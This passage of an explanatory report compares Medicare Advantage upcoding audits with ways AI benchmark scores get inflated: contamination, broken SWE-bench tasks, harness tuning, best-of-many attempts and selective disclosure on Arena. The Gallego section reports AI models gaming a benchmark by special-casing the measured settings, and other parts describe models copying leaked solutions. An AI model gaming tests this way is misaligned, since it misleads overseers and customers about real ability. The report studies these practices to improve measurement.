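CMS has meanwhile started again with a new rule. After asking for ideas in its *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*, it proposed changes to the audits on 16 November 2026 as part of a larger package against fraud. CMS estimates that the changes would let it collect an average of about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). CMS is accepting comments until 19 January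 2027. EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS has set no date for a final rule. Mark (2026), in the investment blog post *What the hell is happening to UnitedHealth?*, says CMS wants to go back to 2018.

A new round of comments could fix the procedural flaw that the Texas court found. Insurers could still argue that the law requires an offset, or that CMS can't change the rules for past years.

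If CMS did collect $9 billion a year, it would recover about 1.7% of what private plans received in 2025, not counting drug coverage. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that CMS expects the whole package to save $90 billion over ten years, and the audits would probably provide most of that. The $9 billion is less than half of the $22 billion that MedPAC expects coding to add to payments in 2026 after the deduction. The two figures overlap only partly, because MedPAC counts true diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have missed, while audits also reject unsupported diagnoses of kinds that are just as common in traditional Medicare.

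### Choosing whom to audit

When CMS can't audit every insurer thoroughly, it can deter more gaming by concentrating on those that game most. High scores alone don't identify them, because some insurers have sicker members. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that ranks insurers by comparing what they would report about the same patients.

Their model resembles the earlier cost model. Each insurer chooses the share of members for whom it reports a diagnosis. Each also has its own deterrence parameter, λ, which multiplies the cost of exaggerating and is low if the insurer is willing to game. If the reward equals the reported share and the cost is λ times the squared exaggeration, the insurer exaggerates by 1/(2λ).

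Chang and colleagues give an example with two insurers. At the first, 5% of members have the condition and λ is 10. It exaggerates by 5 percentage points and reports 10%. At the second, 12% of members have the condition and λ is 30. It exaggerates by 1.7 points and reports nearly 14%. An auditor who picked the insurer with the higher reported share would choose the one that exaggerated less. The auditor also can't calculate λ from these reports, because the true shares are unknown and a report of 10% could come from an honest insurer or from one that invented every case.

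But the auditor can find out which insurer has the lower λ by estimating what each would report for the other's members. If the first insurer had the second one's members, it would report 17% instead of 14%, so it games more. In practice, the auditor trains a statistical model to predict a diagnosis from a patient's characteristics and insurer, then changes only the insurer and measures how the predicted share changes. Repeating this for every pair of insurers gives a ranking.

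The method depends on strong assumptions:

- All insurers face the same rewards and the same basic costs of gaming, apart from λ.
- The data include every patient characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being with each insurer.
- Any remaining difference between insurers' reports on similar patients is due to gaming.

The last assumption is especially doubtful in Medicare. An insurer whose doctors are better at finding real diabetes would appear to be gaming its scores. The method also assumes that patients' other characteristics are reported truthfully, but these would normally include earlier diagnoses, which insurers may have inflated too. If an insurer exaggerates all of its members' illnesses, the model may overestimate how sick they are.

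Chang and colleagues first tested the causal method on simulated data, in which they knew who was gaming. Each dataset had 20 insurers with 500 patients each. When patients' health differed greatly between insurers, auditing the seven insurers it ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method that looks for unusual data points caught 52%, and choosing at random would catch 35%. Ranking insurers by reported diagnoses did worse than chance when patients differed most, because the simulation gave the worst offenders the healthiest patients. When patients didn't differ between insurers, the causal method did slightly worse than the standard one. The simulations also satisfied the causal method's assumptions by design, so they can't show how well it works when those assumptions fail.

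The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues lacked data from private insurers, so they ranked US states instead, using diabetes diagnoses of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. They compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. States that ranked higher for gaming tended to have more for-profit providers, a suspected cause of upcoding. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29, for providers of outpatient physical and speech therapy, and most were not statistically significant. Even if all 104 statistics were unrelated to the ranking, about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The result is also weak evidence about private insurers, whose incentive to add diagnoses is stronger.

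Chang and colleagues recommend running the ranking alongside existing audits before anyone acts on it. CMS could do this easily if it audited every contract, since it would have results for both low- and high-ranked insurers. If the ranking proved reliable, CMS could use it to decide where to take larger samples.

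## How AI developers raise benchmark scores without the same gain in ability

To raise a risk score, an insurer has to get another diagnosis into a patient's record. AI developers have more ways to raise a benchmark score because they build the model and often run the test too. They can train the model on the test's own items or on similar material. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the software around it, give it more time, or allow it more attempts. Developers can do any of these things without intending to cheat.

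### Contamination

Developers train models on text and code from the web, where people post test questions and answers. Unless a developer filters these out, they end up in the training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of short programming problems, which found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most similar to their training data and their results on the least similar ones. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since common types of problems may also be easier.

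Careful developers check for overlap between their training data and benchmarks before they train. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and tasks that matched in meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work showing that matching text alone misses paraphrased test items and datasets derived from a benchmark.

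Outsiders seldom see the training data. They can compare a model's results on older and newer problems, as in the Codeforces check described earlier, or ask the model to recite test items. If it can recite them, the items have leaked, but this doesn't show how many points the leak added to its score.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for about eighteen months. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. The testers then run two sets of automatic checks that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second tests whether the change has broken anything that already worked. A task counts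 as solved only if every check passes.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contained many tasks that were vague or unfair. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task, and in August 2024 it released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 196 of these would take under 15 minutes to fix and 45 would take over an hour.

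On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to stop too. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

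In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the checks required a detail missing from the description. One task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, but its checks require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the checks covered work that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description mentions a single bug, but the checks test fixes for three. OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the 500.

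OpenAI also found leaked solutions. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, while a judge model rated how much they revealed. GPT-5.2 produced the original fix from a snippet of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone.

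The faulty checks make the leaks matter more. If a check requires a name that the task doesn't state, a good programmer can fail while a model that has seen the original fix passes. The best score rose by six points, or 30 tasks, and GPT-5.2 solved about that many near-impossible tasks. Leaks could account for a rise of that size, but they may not have caused this one, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks. Outsiders can't tell because OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out.

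### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. These tasks also come from real projects, but OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks when it questioned models about them, and no model recited a complete fix. Scale Labs reported that the best models at first solved only about 23% of tasks, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%.

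OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, as it released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200, or 27% of the benchmark, were broken. Engineers who reviewed the same tasks, five to each, counted 249 broken tasks, or 34%. Many of the broken tasks had the same faults as those in SWE-bench Verified. Others had misleading descriptions, or checks that an incomplete fix could pass.

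If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a score of 80.3% includes at least ten points from broken tasks. The model might have guessed the unstated requirements, passed weak tests with incomplete fixes, or remembered the original fixes, and the audit doesn't show which.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. These answers were in the test environment, whereas contamination puts answers in the training data. A tester can prevent this copying by deleting the records of later changes.

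Neither benchmark has an agreed successor. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks from scratch instead of collecting them from public projects. The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers had published SWE-bench scores while acknowledging the problem. According to Ganhotra, the launch announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both included notes about signs of memorisation.

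### Targeted training

Training data can also raise a model's benchmark score without containing any of the test's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct method. The researchers rank a sample of documents by similarity to benchmark questions, train a small program to recognise the top tenth, and use it to pick training data from the full collection.

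Other developers fit their training data to a benchmark without setting out to, by trying several mixtures of data and keeping the one with the best benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls all such practices "training on the test task" and doesn't regard them as malpractice. It compares them to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers never banned altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

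To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant.

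The researchers also created such a gap by giving some of the older models one round of this training. Those models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than copies without it. When both groups then received further training, the difference disappeared again.

Memorised answers could have produced the newer models' lead on MMLU, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual version, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, and testers take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when the options weren't listed. The newer models had mostly become better at answering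 multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

If MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, most of the gain on it therefore counts as gaming under the causal test. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because giving every model the same practice problems may remove a real difference in ability as well as a difference in familiarity.

Equal preparation also changes rankings. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat the Llama 2 and Pythia families, but afterwards no family outperformed the others relative to the computing spent on it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the comparison to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before every model trained for each test, and 88% afterwards (ignoring ties; Kendall's tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76).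 Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

This suggests that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But a ranking after equal training shows how well models could perform with that training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who will use a model as it is needs the ordinary score.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on the dataset used to train it. Their own method needs only one question with its answer. The model then practises on the test's questions without the answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. On mathematics tests, versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had specially trained for reasoning beat the original by 27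 points on average. After all the models had practised, this lead almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which stayed ahead and had learned from the outputs of a stronger model. To check that the models hadn't just learned the answers to the questions they practised on, Wang and Heckel let them practise on half of the questions, and they did almost as well on the other half.

All three studies used models that outsiders can download and retrain, with at most 70 billion parameters. For most leading models, outsiders can only change the format of the questions or write new ones and see whether the score drops.

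### When automated search learns the test's settings

Developers increasingly let a model improve a program by trial and error, keeping whichever version scores best. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, tested this method with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models had to speed up programs for an Apple computer's graphics processor on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round, the model proposed a new version. The computer checked whether its output was correct, timed it on a few settings, such as particular problem sizes, and sent the results to the model. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the old one. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the best version once on a setting that had not been used in the search.

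The search produced a program at least 5% faster than the original in 53 of 65 runs. In 16 of the 53 (30%), the gain didn't carry over to the held-out setting. In nine of these cases, the program had adapted to the settings that the search measured. On one task, for example, every measured setting had a parameter *d* equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 added a fast code path for *d* = 2 and left a slow one for everything else. The program became eight times as fast on the measured settings but 10% slower than the original at *d* = 3. Two other programs gave wrong results on the held-out setting, and three relied on statistical patterns in the test data. In the remaining two cases, the hardware was already near its limit, which prevented the gain from appearing. The other 14 cases, 26% of the 53, reflect some kind of overfitting.

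Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the instructions required programs that worked for any setting. But the models sometimes recognised what they were doing. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 called *d* = 2 "the benchmark case" in its notes on the fast route. The study therefore shows that gaming can happen without developers intending it, but it doesn't show that gaming happens purely by chance.

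Three of the task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting, and some models wrote code specifically for it. Gallego repeated those tasks without the information, and the code that depended on it disappeared. On one task, GPT-5.5's program ran 2.3 times as fast as the original on the held-out setting when the model knew about it, but a third slower when it didn't. Yet eight of the nine combinations of task and model passed without the information and seven passed with it, so knowing the setting often made no difference.

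Gallego also proves how much feedback a test can give before its score stops being trustworthy. Suppose the settings are a random sample and the search receives *k* bits of feedback, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. With probability 1 − *β*, the measured score exceeds the true average by at most

*B* × √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*))

where *B* is the range of possible scores and *N* is the number of settings. If the search learns only whether each of ten versions beat the last, and *β* is 5%, the test needs about 530 settings to keep the error within a tenth of the range. With the three settings that Gallego used for each task, the formula guarantees nothing.

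The 30% is a rough figure because it comes from one kind of chip and a single run for each task and model. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, one win didn't recur, and another program again failed on the held-out setting, but for a different reason. A language model also classified the failures, and in a blind check a second model gave the same classification in 15 of 21 cases.

Reading the code reveals obvious special routes, but not all of them. One program with no special route ran at twice the original speed on the measured settings but at a third of it on the held-out one. Testing on a setting that the model can't guess is more reliable. Tests at two of Gallego's held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, revealed programs built only for powers of two.

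### Tuning the harness

On long tasks, the harness also determines how much of its earlier work a model can still access and how long it can run. Developers know their own models best, so through ordinary testing and debugging they tend to find settings that suit those models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. A better harness is a real improvement if customers also get it, but if the developer uses it only for the test, the score overstates the performance customers will get.

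Four developers released models within a week at the start of September 2026, and all four models had a published score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. These scores don't reliably rank the models, because nobody had run all four under the same conditions. Marie found that the companies had tested their own models and taken many of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from each other's announcements. One row of OpenAI's table repeated four numbers from Anthropic's table.

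Copying a published score is fair if the conditions match. Often they don't, or readers can't tell. Anthropic and Meta both reported results for two older models on AutomationBench, a test of office-style automation tasks:

| Model | Anthropic's announcement | Meta's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Claude Opus 5 leads in both columns, but a reader who took its score from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol's from Meta would put GPT-5.6 Sol 20 points ahead. The same model's score differs by 23 points or more between columns, while the four new models are only 8 points apart on DeepSWE. Marie suspects the gap between columns comes from differences in the benchmark version, harness, budget or scoring, but the announcements don't give enough detail to tell which.

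Outsiders can detect this kind of tuning by running every model in the same harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that the SWE-bench maintainers did this in February 2026 with a small program of their own. The Center for AI Safety also uses one setup for all models. A common harness may still suit some models better than others, so the ranking may not hold in a different harness. Outsiders also cannot rerun private tests, such as the internal programming benchmark on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5.

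### Effort and number of attempts

Many models can use more or less computing to answer a question. A developer can therefore raise its model's score by choosing the highest effort setting, and can make the model look better still by comparing that score with rivals' results at lower settings. The mismatch needn't be deliberate, because a rival's published result may be old.

Extra attempts can raise scores even more. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 30% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 83%. Whether this gain reflects real ability depends on who picks the successful attempt. If the tester picks it using the answer key, customers without the key can't do the same. If the model can check its own work, for example by running a program and timing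 it, customers get the benefit too, at five times the cost.

A harness can accidentally give a model extra attempts. If it restarts every run that crashes, and runs crash more often on hard tasks, the model gets extra attempts where they help most. To detect such effects, outsiders have to rerun the test with a fixed budget and number of attempts, or compare the cost per task if the developer reports it.

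Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* how much picking the best of many attempts can raise a score. They studied benchmarks that compare models' attempts to speed up real software with a human expert's solution. On GSO, which has 102 tasks, the best of eight models matched or beat the expert on 41% of tasks with a single submission. With the best of ten submissions for each task, the share was 77%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the 39 tasks on which the expert's speed-up held reliably across different machines.

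### How the scoring rule alone moves ranks

Even with the same harness and the same number of attempts, models can change places if the tester combines the results differently. Chen and colleagues compared GSO with SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark with 498 tasks. GSO counts the tasks on which a model's correct solution is at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the model's speed-up by the expert's to get a ratio for each task, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean:

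score = *N* / (sum of 1/ratio over all *N* tasks)

A task on which the model matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task at the minimum ratio adds 1,000. A model that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum ratio on one would score 498 / 1,497, or 0.33. The same results would score 99.8% under GSO's rule.

Eight models appear on both public leaderboards, which disagree on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs. To see how much the severe penalty mattered, Chen and colleagues recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum:

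| Model | Rank on GSO | Rank on SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency rank with capped penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The cap changed six of the eight ranks, although the models' solutions stayed the same. The new order matches GSO's except that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are swapped, so the penalty explains most of the disagreement between the two leaderboards. The capped version isn't necessarily correct, because someone who runs critical software may want one disastrous slowdown to outweigh hundreds of successes. Chen and colleagues offer the cap only to test how sensitive the ranking is.

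A developer who reads SWE-fficiency's scoring rule can also see which improvements would raise a model's score most. The ten worst tasks make up between 59% and 83% of each model's sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task makes up a third of the sum. Matching the expert on that one task would have raised the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.339. Doubling the speed of its code on a task where it already matched the expert would have added less than 0.0001.

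## How choosing which results to publish inflates leaderboard ranks

Picking the best of several attempts raises a model's score on a single task. Developers can do the same with whole models, by testing many versions in private and publishing only the winner. In 2025 this kind of selective disclosure led to a public dispute over Arena, the website that ranks models by visitors' votes. (At the time it went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena.)

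### From votes to points

Arena calls each paired comparison a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe its ratings as coefficients from a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Here the outcome is whether a given model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the conversion from these ratings to the points on the leaderboard:

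points = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × rating

The factor in brackets is about 173.7. A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of their battles.

The points are estimates from a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues calculate a standard error of 347.4/√*n*, where *n* is the number of votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### The best of 27 equal models

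Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model under different names, and each receives 3,000 votes. Their measured scores will still differ by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 13 points. A developer who publishes only the highest score therefore gains about 13 points from luck.

| Identical copies tested | Expected best, in standard errors above the mean | Points gained with 1,000 votes each | Points gained with 3,000 votes each |
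|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by entering two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

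### Counting the private versions

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer battles than rivals' models. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with past copies of the leaderboard.

The published records leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each who they were and who had trained them. (Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so these questions shouldn't have affected the ranking.) They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 Meta versions on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.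 They found none from academic labs.

A model's replies about who made it are imperfect evidence. Arena's experimental routers, which pass each question to another model, gave replies identifying themselves as ChatGPT or a Google model. Some of the Meta attributions rest on only one or two replies. The total could also be too low, because the replies from 14 private models never identified their developer.

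Singh and colleagues say that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favoured companies test many versions. LMArena replies that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as its system could handle. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that everyone may test several versions, so the earlier rules apparently left this unclear.

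### How much of the gain is luck?

Real versions of a model differ in ability, so the best of them may deserve a higher score. Singh and colleagues compared two release candidates for a larger Aya-Vision model. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. In a simulation of versions that differ in strength, testing 20 raised the best score by about 50 points. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several versions while the rival entered only one.

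The operators objected to an earlier form of the first simulation, which had shown a gain of about 100 points. Their *Feedback on Figure 7* says that the simulation only drew random numbers from a normal distribution, and that the researchers' choice of spread determined the result. It also says that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. The operators ran their own simulation with identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points in the table above.

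In their revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate individual battles, estimate ratings from them, and treat identical and differing versions of a model separately. They agree that the gain from choosing among identical versions vanishes as votes accumulate, but argue that the gain from choosing among differing versions remains, and they still call it bias.

Suppose, for example, that the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 3,000 votes. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 21, and the highest is on average 42 points above the mean. About 38 of those points reflect a version that really does win more votes, and only 4 are luck. LMArena considers the 38 points a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

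That defence works only if the versions that win more votes are also better. Suppose half of the variance in true scores comes from ability and half from a style that voters like. Then style accounts for 19 of the 38 points. Adding the 4 points from luck, the published score is inflated by 23 points by the causal test. More votes would remove only the 4 points from luck.

### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, linked one of them, Maverick, to an Arena score of 1,417, but credited the score to an "experimental chat version". That version reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version to the public. Arena added it to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).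 Models on the leaderboard are often only a few points apart, so a drop of 30 places may exaggerate the difference between the two versions.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version of Maverick to appeal to human voters. This customisation explains the high rank better than luck does. Customers who downloaded Maverick got a different model. LMArena also released the results of more than 2,000 battles for public review and promised to tighten its rules.

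Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, discussed the episode with the Financial Times as he was leaving the company. He said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Using different models in this way is also selective disclosure. If one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80, a developer can advertise 80 for both although neither version scores 80 on both. LeCun's reported remarks don't show how much the practice raised any particular score.

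### Learning from Arena's votes

Private testing also gives developers data on what Arena's visitors ask, because a company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question they put to it. Companies whose models run on someone else's servers could use published data or request a fifth of the data on their own models.

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles that included its models. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they cover different sets of models. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but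 under more restrictive licences. These add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The shares were unequal partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On one day a Google model appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers sampled, or 34%, while the model from Reka, a start-up, never exceeded 3.3%. Each figure is the highest of several noisy daily estimates, which inflates it more for companies with many models, but chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. LMArena says it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

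To measure how useful the data is, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on about 166,000 examples each, varying only the share that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
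|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. If Arena's visitors voted as GPT-4o did, this would add about 205 points to the leaderboard score, 16 times the gain from luck with 27 identical copies.

LMArena objects that the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself, because it used a fixed set of questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose that set, ArenaHard, because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But that correlation is across existing models, and new training might not raise both scores equally, so the 205 points are only a rough guide to the gain on Arena.

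Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU results as a sign that the models had adapted to Arena without improving in general. MMLU is a weak check on this, because a model could get much better at answering people's everyday questions without scoring higher on an academic test. New conversations from another website would have been a better check.

Some of the benefit could come from repeated questions. Of the questions Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Arena's voters also have unusual interests. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A developer who trains on such data can prepare a model for next month's voters, much as targeted training prepares a model for a fixed test.

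### Correcting for style

Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that voters also tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. Such preferences may be one reason some experienced users distrust the ranking. Willison's favourite model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranked 20th.

Since the ratings come from a logistic regression, an analyst can correct for a style feature by adding it as another term:

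log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + *γ*(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' ratings, *s* measures the feature in each reply, such as its length, and *γ* is the strength of voters' preference for that feature. The regression can separate the effect of style from the rest because the same models meet many times and the longer reply doesn't always come from the same model.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles when A's reply is one unit longer, and in 50% when it is one unit shorter. A writes the longer reply nine times out of ten, so it wins 59% overall and leads by 63 points. The regression attributes part of that lead to length and estimates that A would lead by only 35 points if the replies were equally long. If a third model's replies were usually as long as B's and it led B by 50 points, it would rank below A before the correction and above A afterwards.

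Statisticians make the same kind of adjustment when they compare two hospitals' death rates while holding patients' age constant. A hospital can't control its patients' ages, but a developer can train its model to write longer replies, so the correction changes incentives as well as ranks. In the cost model described earlier, it reduces the weight on length to about zero, so developers no longer gain by padding replies. Arena can go further than Medicare's uniform deduction because it can measure the length of every reply, whereas Medicare can't see which diagnoses an insurer would have left out if those diagnoses didn't raise its payments.

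The correction can remove too much. If longer replies win partly because they contain more useful information, *γ* includes the value of that information, and a thorough model loses points it deserves. The correction can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone thought to measure. If voters like flattery and the regression has no term for it, developers can still gain by making their models flatter people.

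### What Arena changed

Arena's rules now close the gap that Llama 4 exposed. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard includes only models that the public can use or that their developers have publicly committed to releasing within two weeks. For an unreleased model, the developer must confirm in writing that the ranked model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers must also keep a ranked model available for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the test can't be stopped and Arena will publish the score.

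Private testing continues, and Arena has adopted only part of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but Arena's capacity may restrict the number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quotas |
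| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

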